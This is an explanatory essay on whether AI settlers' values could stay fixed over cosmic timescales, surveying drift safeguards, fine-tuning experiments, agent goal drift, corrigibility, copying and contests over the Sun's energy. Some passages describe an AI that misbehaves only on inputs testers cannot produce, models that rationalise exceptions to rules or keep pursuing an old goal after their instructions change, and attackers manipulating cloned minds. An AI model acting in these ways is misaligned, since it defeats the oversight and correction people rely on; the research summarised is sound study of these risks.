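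The result is less reassuring when the goal is not at an end of the corridor. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell. Under the same mapping, the new fourth cell is worth 1 and the new third cell about a half, so the agent would move to the fourth. That is correct if its designers meant "one step from the right" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left". Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old corridor, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant. Settlers whose goal was to protect human life would face the same difficulty on a larger scale if they met uploaded minds, or descendants of humans who no longer resembled us.

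De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models, requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. An agent that cared only about its own sensory input would avoid the problem, because its possible inputs do not change. He rejects this solution because designers want to change the world, and such an agent might do better by tampering with its sensors.

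New arguments can have a similar effect even when an AI settler's beliefs about the world stay the same. The settler might discover that two of its principles conflict, or hear an argument for interpreting one of them differently. Whether the resulting change counts as drift or as a better understanding of the original goal depends on what the founders wanted, and they may never have considered the question.

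### Safeguards against drift, and their costs

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution facing an important or unfamiliar decision should start up a fresh copy of its original AI. The copy's values would have had no time to drift. It would learn only what it needed to judge the case, give its answer and shut down.

Restarting an AI from its original state stops small risks from adding up. An AI with a 1% chance of changing its goals in each century of experience has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 years unchanged. If it returns to its original state every century, the risk in any one century stays at 1%. An institution could reduce the risk further by asking 25 copies and following the majority. If each copy drifted independently, the chance that most of them did so in a given century would be around 5 in 100 billion billion. The same calculation applies to bits,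 but independence is much harder to defend for copies of a mind, because an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accordingly claim only that voting can remove drift that is effectively random.

To catch other kinds of drift, they would compare copies that have learned different things:

- If several copies hear the same evidence in different orders and reach different conclusions, something irrelevant has affected their judgement.
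- If a less-informed copy hears a fair summary of what a better-informed one now wants, and is sure that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the better-informed copy has probably drifted.

Other AI systems could supervise experienced ones, put them through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations. But testing could miss an AI that plans to misbehave only when it sees something testers cannot produce but it can easily recognise, such as the factors of a very large number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest extra supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools for reading an AI's goals directly from its computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough.

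An institution that still feared drift in its AI systems could ban the arguments that cause it, stop philosophical inquiry altogether, or, in the extreme case, halt technological progress so that no new situations arise. Values that would not withstand examination might then survive because nobody is allowed to examine them. But it is unclear how the institution would recognise every dangerous line of thought in advance, since the most dangerous would exploit a flaw that the systems' designers had not noticed. Stagnation is also less suited to a society that has to industrialise unfamiliar star systems than to one that stays at home, and halting technological progress too early could prevent a civilisation from leaving Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

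The milder safeguards have drawbacks too. A central authority on what the goals mean can keep everyone's interpretation consistent, but it is a single point of failure, and settlers many light-years away would need an authority of their own. If the AI systems can suffer, repeatedly resetting and stress-testing them might be a moral catastrophe. Almost every method that blocks unwanted drift also blocks changes of mind the founders would have welcomed.

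Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that information can be preserved and that a dominant institution could protect itself. They are less sure that people can give AI the intended goals, or that those goals will not drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, which a stagnant society could manage. Their figure of at least 20% for a trillion years is only the probability that such stability is feasible.

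Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, imagines a more direct use of stored copies, in which a virtual world of digital people resets itself whenever any key feature changes. This would work even if nobody understood the cause of the change, but it would require complete control over the computers that run the virtual world. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in and describes his earlier treatment of it as hand-wavy.

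### Tomasik's doubts about goal preservation

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik accepts that advanced agents would have good reason to try to preserve their goals. He quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered the agent to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now values, so it would go to great lengths to avoid being altered. Tomasik also grants that a drifting civilisation may eventually become stable, like a golf ball that drops into a hole.

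He still leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve. One reason is that AGI may turn out to be a society of interacting parts, like an economy or an ecosystem. Its goals would emerge from the balance among its members, so there would be no single description of them to protect. Software is also easier to change than a brain. Human values have kept some common features partly because our brains are similar and evolve slowly. Without a determined effort to preserve goals, AGI might therefore speed up value drift.

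Self-improvement also puts an agent's values at risk. Tomasik quotes an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI which rewrites itself a billion times without proving each change correct is practically certain to go wrong. This holds unless the risk per rewrite is tiny. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of causing damage, a billion rewrites will produce about 1,000 damaging changes on average. If the chance is one in a billion, the AI has a 37% chance of avoiding damage. Tomasik doubts that proofs will be available, because the AI systems people build are learned networks whose workings are hard to interpret.

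This argument depends on the number of rewrites, not the number of years. Settlers who had reached technological maturity would have few improvements left to make and could run the same software for a billion years. They would still have to keep their values intact through the earlier rewrites, but those might number only in the thousands, and the settlers could test each one for as long as they liked. If they had rivals, they could have too little time for that testing. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Tomasik quotes, thinks competition would change which values prevail even if each AI's own values were well protected.

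Tomasik's most important point for early choices is that even if a civilisation eventually fixes its goals, they may have changed so much by then that people today would find them alien. He compares us to a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that the trend will continue forever. If settlement starts before anyone can preserve goals, each colony's values might drift a long way before becoming fixed. If the ability to preserve goals comes first, the probes could permanently keep the values they were launched with, but those values might not resemble ours.

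### Further training in current models

A current language model can already be copied exactly, because it is a file of numbers. Experiments can test whether its values survive further training. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text and then shape its conduct by fine-tuning it on example answers or by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards some of its answers. Researchers can install a value, continue with other training and measure how much of the value is left.

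In some experiments, an agent's earlier values have very little effect on its choices after further training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of egalitarian rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples instead showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, this fell to 13%. In conversation, however, the two versions of the model showed about the same knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally, so an institution that checked the model's loyalty only by interviewing it would have missed the change.

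Whether a value survives later training also depends on the subject of that training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned a small model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. The model scored 60.2% on a test of such compassion before fine-tuning and 35.7% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness. When it was fine-tuned on programming instead, for the same amount, it scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change. The main test had only 30 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of training is large.

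Other values have proved more durable. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four openly available models to act cautiously in simulated tasks, such as clearing disk space without deleting important files. When he then trained them to be helpful, 84% of the improvement in safety remained, although he had expected this training to undo it.

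In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and fairness in a model, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. On a broad measure of misaligned behaviour, its score fell by 0.08 points, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. On the medical questions, its score fell by 0.31 points, almost as much as the other model's 0.35. The training did more to limit the spread of the damage to other behaviour than to prevent it in medical answers. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, the experiment cannot show whether the beneficial traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

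A rule can also survive while its application changes. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a short constitution and then rewarded it for breaking one of the rules. The earlier training at most slowed the model in learning to break the rule, although some other trained traits survived. When the model gave a harmful answer, it usually reasoned first that its rules did not cover the request. This resembles the problem of shifting concepts, except that here the reward encouraged the model to find an exception.

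Replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones, is one remedy that works well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) studied installing values from the start of training. Training its models on 60,000 examples of ordinary chemistry teaching raised the success rate of attempts to make them misbehave from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the old safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

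Replay preserves what an agent learned first, whether good or bad. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes simple learners that acquired restraint from people and then moved to an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. With full replay, the network almost never broke the rules it had learned, but without replay it always did. When 2,000 rounds in the unrestrained environment came first, the network with full replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds with people. Because of this path dependence, settlers that used replay to protect their values would also preserve the mistakes of their early training.

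### Long use and learning from other models

Current models can drift from their goals without further training, because a long task gives them so much else to respond to. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and exposed them to competing ones over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted to some extent and increasingly copied patterns in what they had already read.

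Newer models did much better on the same kind of task in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). Each model managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to favour the environment. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its instructions, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

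This suggests a weakness in the plan to consult a fresh copy of the original AI. The copy has not drifted, but it has to learn about the situation, and if it learns from a drifted predecessor's records, it may inherit the drift. An institution would need records from several sources, or a judge that is good at recognising when a record shows someone else's mistakes.

Settlers might also create successors by training them on the outputs of existing AI systems instead of copying an original. Traits can then pass to the successors through seemingly unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves and have it write random-looking number sequences. They then train a "student" copy of the base model on these sequences and ask it to name its favourite animal.

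Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students on 10,000 such sequences. In their strongest result with the standard instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. Without any standard instructions at test time, it mentioned them in only 13%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving the rest unchanged. It disappeared when the researchers adjusted the whole model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit a trait.

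Other results suggest that the effect would be hard to filter out where it does occur. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws from its distribution of first numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small models. The signal was therefore largely in how often certain numbers appeared. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a related trait rather than the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait could miss it. Error correction would not help, because every number arrives exactly as the teacher wrote it. Settlers who wanted to keep their values would do better to copy the original than to train a successor on the outputs of its descendants.

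These experiments provide very little evidence about what would happen over millions of years. They typically involve a few thousand training examples or a few dozen steps, and the researchers often chose the training to break something. The models had no supervisors who could reload an earlier version. The experiments do show that goals can change while a computer works perfectly, and that the amount of change depends heavily on how designers install and maintain those goals.

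Testing alone also could not establish the required reliability. If an agent operates for n years without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. A configuration needs a yearly failure rate of about 7 in 10 billion for an even chance of lasting a billion years. Showing this by observation would take more than 4 billion years of operation without a failure. A billion copies could accumulate that in just over four years, but their failures would not be independent, and the test would not expose them to the discoveries and arguments of the next million years. Confidence over such periods would have to come from understanding why the goals are stable.

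### Fixed and correctable agents

A settler with fixed values resists any change to its goals, even one that its makers later want. This stops anyone from overriding the founders' intentions, but also from correcting their mistakes. A settler that AI researchers would call corrigible lets an authorised person or group change its goals. This allows mistakes to be corrected, but it requires trusting whoever holds the authority.

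A corrigible agent must still preserve its willingness to accept correction and its understanding of who may correct it. Both can drift in the same ways as any other goal. An instruction to obey "the elected government of Earth" could become as unclear as the temperature goal in de Blanc's example if Earth had several governments, or none.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist goal drift more strongly may be harder to correct. In one of their tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, either because they did not detect the change or because their own past behaviour outweighed it.

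The conflict is not inevitable. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told their models to act as a careless medical adviser, average scores fell by 0.25 points for an ordinary model and by 0.12 for the one with beneficial traits. Both improved about equally when told to be careful. Training can apparently make a model resist some changes and remain open to others, but somebody has to decide which changes it should resist. The traits the researchers tested included corrigibility, which remains a relative weakness of recent models.

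Leading AI companies currently choose correction over fixed values. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives reasons for most of its principles and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. If Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical commitments. Anthropic limits this priority to the present phase of AI development and justifies it on the grounds that training may have given the model flawed values. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intentions the foundation of its models' other values, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

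Both policies suit AI systems that people can watch and retrain. A probe at another star would wait years for a correction, and might have to judge whether the sender still had the authority to give one. Both companies revised these documents during 2026. Settlers from a probe that carried such a document would start with the version current at launch, and the clause about who may revise it could matter more than all the others.

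## How copies fix the make-up of a population

A copied AI settler has the original's skills, memories and goals from the moment it starts running, whereas a human child takes about two decades to grow up and may reject much of what its parents believe. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime, as long as there is hardware to run the copies. A population that doubles every 25 years, which is fast for humans, takes about 750 years to grow a billionfold, while one that doubles every month takes two and a half years.

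Through copying, a few originals could become the ancestors of almost everyone. If their copies resist value drift, whoever picks the originals also decides what almost everyone wants.

### Clans descended from a few people

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by emulations of human brains, called ems. To make one, engineers scan a brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. All the copies of one original human form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that most ems will descend from a few hundred people. A single clan could have billions or even trillions of members, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book.

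A few originals would be enough because copying removes the limit on how much work the best person can do. Today the second-best lawyer has plenty of clients because the best one has limited time. With ems, as Hanson told Gizmodo, someone could train one good lawyer and make a billion copies. Slightly worse lawyers would then find little work.

In Hanson's scenario, clan members trust each other more than families or identical twins do today. A clan borrows money, accepts legal liability and takes part in politics as a unit. Large clans also discriminate against less common ones, so being common brings increasing returns, as in Arthur's market.

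The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson does not follow his own reasoning far enough. If employers copy only a hand-picked few, they should prefer the most robot-like people, humble workaholics content to serve, and most of the human detail in Hanson's account would be wrong. Hanson does expect ems to be unusually conscientious and agreeable and to work perhaps 12 hours a day, so the two differ partly in degree. On either view, employers' preferences would shape the character of the whole population. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that if there is a market for compliance, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, with every member's consent.

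The builders of a probe could select even more narrowly than an employer. A probe needs to carry only one AGI, which could be copied to make every settler at every star the probe's descendants reach. Hanson does not forecast what those settlers would be like. He guesses that the em era will last only a year or two before the economy changes again, and he thinks minds running much faster than ours would find space travel unbearably slow. But his argument about copying applies to any software, and an AI switched off until arrival would not notice the journey.

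### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour clans whose members are willing to die for the group. He calls such a clan a superorganism. In a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

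Superorganisms get their advantage from deleting copies freely. A superorganism could save a worker's state when it is rested and at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. It could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Workers who cared about their own survival would rather escape deletion. In a market where wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even a modest advantage for superorganisms could leave such workers unable to afford the hardware they run on.

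Shulman gives the example of a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. People who want to live would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism would regard the losses as ordinary deletion and run new copies on the captured hardware.

A government could also staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one thoroughly tested mind, enough to assign one to each of the other residents. Shulman notes that such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny.

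In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain and less useful than Shulman assumes. Loyalty is often strong at the small scale of organisms and companies, but much weaker across species and nations. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Copies that adapt to different jobs may not be able to merge what they have learned easily, and a single version that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits. An em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware, which requires much less than devotion to a superorganism.

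This disagreement is mainly about whether a clan would act as one. Hanson accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs would be copies of the same highly trained em, and a population can have a fixed make-up without being united. His point about adaptation is a bigger problem for the idea that settlers would stay the same. Copies at different stars would face different conditions for centuries, and anyone trying to find and remove the resulting differences would have to work across light-years.

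### When copies want different things

In MacAskill's example of a regime staffed by copies of Stalin, everyone in the government and the army shares the ruler's values. Whether this makes the regime safe depends on what Stalin wanted. If he wanted communism to prevail everywhere, his copies would all want the same outcome, but if he wanted to rule, each copy would want to rule and only one could. Copies with his character would also have good reason to fear one another, since Stalin had around a million people killed between 1936 and 1938, in a purge that extended to his own party.

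A goal is indexical if it refers to whoever holds it, as "I want to survive" does. Two identical programs with an indexical goal can have incompatible aims, so Bostrom and Shulman limit their claim to AI systems with non-indexical goals, which a designer can copy to get a population with identical motives. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply similarly argued that ems who all put the individual first would gain little from sharing that value, but that ems could work as a superorganism if they put a particular chain of command above their own lives, even if they disagreed about most other things.

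Shulman argues that even a selfish original would have a reason to make its copies less selfish. If it cares equally about two future copies of itself, it will probably get more of what it wants by making them care about each other. A dictator could similarly alter every copy to serve the original. But he would then be relying on new minds with an edited goal, and would have to make sure the edit had worked.

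Even selfish copies might not mind deletion, depending on what they think counts as survival. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. A mind that held the first view might regard its deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy from the night before carried on.

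Distance could also reduce conflict. A settler that wants to own a star system can have one without depriving a copy of itself at another star. The two are more likely to clash over something they both want but cannot share, such as an unclaimed system between them or authority over both colonies.

### The founder effect in bacteria

A few founders can also come to dominate by chance. In what biologists call a founder effect, the make-up of a small founding group has a lasting influence on that of its descendants. *Gene surfing in expanding populations* explains that when a species spreads, only the few individuals that happen to arrive first supply the genes for the new territory. Human genetic diversity falls almost linearly with distance from Africa, a pattern that reflects our ancestors' migration.

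Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, found that chance can have a large effect on the make-up of a large founding population if the population is spreading. This differs from Pólya's urn, in which chance has little effect when the founding population is large. The researchers mixed equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that were genetically identical except that one made a yellow fluorescent protein and the other a cyan one. They placed a droplet containing about a million cells on a plate of nutrient jelly and photographed the growing colony for four days.

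The area under the original droplet remained a fine mixture of both colours. Outside it, the colony separated into single-coloured streaks, many of which died out as the colony grew, leaving a few large sectors that reached the edge. In another colony, which started with 95% yellow and 5% cyan cells, two cyan patches still grew into sectors that reached the edge. Cells from the sectors grew at the same rate as the ancestral strain, so neither strain had an advantage.

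Only cells near the colony's edge could pass on their genes to the new territory. Hallatschek and colleagues calculated that this layer was about 70 micrometres wide by multiplying the speed of the edge, 0.013 micrometres per second, by the 90 minutes a cell took to double. The colony was huge, but few cells determined its future make-up at any one time, so luck had a large effect. Behind the edge, the pattern hardly changed.

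The borders between sectors wandered sideways as the colony grew. Where two borders met, the sector between them lost its place at the edge and could spread no further. But the edge of a round colony gets longer as it grows, which pulls the borders apart until they stop meeting. Hallatschek and colleagues infer that the number of surviving sectors depends on the size of the original droplet, not the number of cells in it. They expect the number to grow roughly as the droplet's radius to the power 0.35, so a droplet twice as wide would leave only about a quarter more sectors. Baker's yeast gave similar results, but with more sectors and straighter borders.

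*The influence of explicit local dynamics on range expansions* reports that chance at the frontier of an expanding population can leave patterns that look like the work of natural selection, so biologists risk mistaking one for the other. Even harmful variants can become common at the frontier, according to *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities. By analogy, if AI settlers of two equally good designs started out side by side near the Sun, and each colony sent probes only to neighbouring stars, distant regions might each end up with a single design. Someone who later found a thousand star systems full of the same agent might make a similar mistake and assume it had beaten its rivals on merit.

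The analogy has several limits. The bacteria could not move, so their offspring stayed next to them. *Spatial soft sweeps* (Paulose, Hermisson and Hallatschek, 2019) associates compact regions of common descent with this kind of short-range spread. Probes could travel much farther. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has hardly any advancing frontier, so the cargo list determines who lives where. Settlers could also send software by radio into regions that others had already occupied, which would blur the boundaries between sectors.

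A flat plate also differs from open space. García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024), in *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers*, grew two strains inside a gel, where colonies could expand in every direction. Sectors still formed, but in their computer model the sectors merged only at first and then split, so their number rose steadily. The Milky Way's disc is much wider than it is thick, so settlement there would be more like growth on a plate, but expansion to other galaxies would be three-dimensional. According to *Spatial structure*, strains that help each other grow can also break up single-strain sectors, so designs that depended on one another might stay mixed.

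### One design or many

A sender who can control the mixture has to decide whether to use one design everywhere. Suppose that there are 100 star systems, and that every design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw that sooner or later ends any settlement using it. With one design, all 100 settlements fail together with a probability of 1%, and otherwise none do. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one fails is

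1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose 100 settlements each have a 1% chance of being flawed. If copies of one AI run them all, they share any flaw that AI has, so the chance that all 100 are flawed is also 1%. If independently designed AIs run them, that chance is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The expected number of flawed settlements is one in either case.

These figures support variety only if each failure stays local. If a settlement simply breaks down, the others are unharmed and its neighbours could resettle the system. But a flaw that makes one settlement attack the rest could destroy all 100, and at least one of 100 different designs is likely to have such a flaw.

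| Number of designs in 100 systems | At least one system fails | All fail, if failures stay local | All are lost, if any failure spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero | 63% |

Most real cases would lie between the last two columns. Let s be the chance that a flawed design destroys all the other settlements. With n designs, the chance of losing everything is about 1 − (1 − 0.01s)ⁿ. This equals the 1% risk of a single design when s is about 1% for 100 designs, or about 10% for ten. A sender who mainly wants to avoid total loss is therefore better off with 100 designs than with one only if fewer than about one flaw in 100 would spread everywhere. A sender who wants to minimise average losses has no reason to prefer variety in this model, because the average loss is one system if failures stay local and more if they spread.

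How far failures spread depends partly on whether defenders can hold a star system against an attacker, and partly on the type of attack. Identical copies have a weakness that the 1% figure leaves out. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker who obtains one copy of a digital mind can experiment on it until some manipulation works, then use the same method on the whole clan of copies. A flaw that would almost never have mattered by accident could become fatal everywhere if an opponent deliberately exploited it. A single design would therefore need much more testing than any one of 100 designs.

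Variety also helps less if the designs are not independent. Developers might build all 100 from the same base model or train them on the same data. If a tenth of each design's risk comes from a flaw that all of them share, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000, however many designs there are. If the flaw is a mistaken moral view that everyone holds at launch, even designs from rival companies would probably have it.

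### Votes and shares

Copying upsets any rule that gives each person something, such as a vote. Suppose a colony of 1,000 minds votes on whether to send out more probes, and 600 are in favour. If one opponent makes 201 copies of itself before the vote, the proposal loses by 601 to 600. Shulman and Bostrom call such copies "voting-clones". In their later paper, they conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

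A universal basic income funded from a fixed budget shrinks with every new copy, until it falls below what a human needs to live. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most would not protect humans either. Digital minds may be so cheap to run that the sum that keeps a human alive for another day could keep one of them alive for another year. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that parents might have to post a bond to cover their offspring's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. They argue that humans would accept such limits for themselves if they could produce a baby every few minutes.

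Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a mind might have to share its vote with its copies. The opponent of the probes and its 201 copies would then each have 1/202 of a vote, and the motion would pass by 600 to 400. Counting all copies of a mind as one voter has the same effect, and it fits Hanson's scenario, in which clans already act as political units. Bostrom and Shulman also note that the law holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two recent copies may be more alike than a person is to their younger self. This is some reason to treat copies as sharing rights and responsibilities.

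The proposal becomes harder to defend as copies diverge. Two copies that part at launch and live at different stars for 10,000 years may have less in common than two strangers, yet they would still share one vote, and somebody would have to decide which of them casts it if they disagree. If the law recognised copies as separate people after a certain time, anyone who copied early enough would gain votes by waiting. If it instead required a certain amount of difference, a clan could add superficial differences to each copy. A designer could also avoid the rule by building new minds that have nothing in common except how they vote.

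These difficulties arise partly because nobody has settled what counts as one person. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. They also hold that a mind's origin should not affect its moral status, though they allow that beings of equal status may have different political rights if there are strong practical reasons. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises their approach as too anthropomorphic, because it adapts ideas from human rights declarations that may not fit digital minds.

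Hanson agrees that one vote per em would work badly and suggests giving faster ems more votes. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an em that split its hardware among ten slower copies would gain no votes. But anyone who could afford more hardware could buy more votes, and officials would have to monitor ems intrusively to check how fast each one was running.

Shares in star systems raise the same problem, with more at stake. If every mind alive on a set date receives an equal share, everyone has a reason to make as many copies as possible beforehand. If the authorities draw up the list of recipients before copying becomes cheap, they avoid that race, but minds created later get nothing unless an owner gives or sells them something. Any rule that depends on a later count would be hard to enforce between stars. A census from a colony 100 light-years away is a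 century old when it arrives, and by then the colony could have made many more copies.

Copying could also protect a minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold humans' rights and would design their successors to want the same. They ask whether it is fair to engineer a population's consent this way, even to an arrangement that is good for everyone. They also acknowledge that exact copies of a committed enforcer could maintain tyrannical rule as well as minority rights.

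## Why the first division of star systems might hold

Settlers who keep their original goals still lose their influence if a stronger rival takes their star. The second premise of the argument for lasting effects is that whoever takes a star system first can keep it. If that is right, a party with a brief lead while the stars are unclaimed could turn it into permanent control.

### From Earth to the Sun to the galaxy

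One model from recent work on space governance divides the competition into three stages. In the first, one actor may dominate Earth, most likely by controlling the best AI or mastering self-copying machinery. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun, where one actor may build a Dyson swarm faster than everyone else. If several actors share the Sun, they then compete for the galaxy. The model's proponent puts about 70% of the weight on the first stage, 30% on the second and almost none on the third.

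The last stage counts for so little because a swarm would give its builder a large advantage over anyone who leaves early. Suppose one actor heads straight for Alpha Centauri while another stays behind to build a swarm. The traveller has to use rockets, which would struggle to make the trip in under a century, or a sail pushed by lasers, whose beam the swarm builder could block. The swarm builder gains enough energy to launch probes to thousands of stars and perhaps to stop anyone else from leaving. On this view, the division of the Sun's energy largely determines who gets the stars.

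### How a short head start grows

The estimates for the Sun start from Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, in which machines mine 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years. Steady exponential growth produces this pattern. The total mined grows a hundredfold in those four years, which is a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.16, each year. It therefore doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the swarm would have only a thousandth of its final size after 25 years. But a thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth and nearly 20 billion times the power humanity uses.

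A rival who starts later with the same machines stays the same number of years behind. At this growth rate, a four-year delay leaves the leader 100 times larger than the rival. The three-stage model gives a factor of about 80 because its growth is not perfectly steady, so if the leader began with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need about $40 billion to draw level. In the model, the leader is also about five times ahead after 36 years, which includes the time needed to process and place the last batch of collectors. With steady growth, a 17-month head start would give the same fivefold lead.

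The faster the machines copy themselves, the less time it takes to build up such a lead:

| Doubling time | Head start for a fivefold lead | Head start for a hundredfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 weeks | 7 months |
| 7 months | 17 months | 4 years |
| 2.5 years | 6 years | 17 years |

The ratio stops growing when the material or the sunlight runs out. If two builders use up a shared stock, a fivefold lead gives the leader five sixths of it, and a hundredfold lead gives the leader 99%. The leader could also put collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the rival's. Both builders might then keep moving collectors inwards until the collectors could no longer get rid of their heat.

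This assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. If the late starter's machines double twice as fast, the late starter makes up a four-year delay four years after starting.

Critics of the model doubt that anyone would get such a head start. A country that can build self-copying factories in space can also build them on Earth, and its rivals would know how far a year's delay could set them back. They would not wait, just as the United States would not choose to give up a century of economic growth. The model's proponent answers that a weaker power might gamble on space while the leading ones invested at home.

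One economy might also win the contest by far outgrowing the others on Earth before anyone builds a swarm. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries nearly 9,000 times the power humanity uses, which leaves room for such growth, although waste heat and a shortage of land would stop it well before it used all that light.

Secrecy would be difficult too. The proponent gives about a 20% chance that a builder could hide the early stages, for example by posing as an asteroid-mining company or working on the far side of the Sun. But somebody would first have to develop the factories, which one critic expects to take a programme larger than Apollo. A growing swarm would also give off heat that infrared telescopes could detect.

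### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether economic growth alone could give a country this kind of dominance. When all economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output, so larger economies might grow faster. In the simplest version,

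Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's size at the start and k is a constant. Suppose two countries that do not trade start at 60 and 40. By the time the larger reaches 600, the smaller has only reached 100, and when the larger is at 6,000, the smaller is at about 118. The larger country's share has gone from 60% to 98%. The formula eventually gives an infinite economy, so it can only describe a limited period.

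If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, and the leading country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable gain from AI would raise the United States' share to about 70%.

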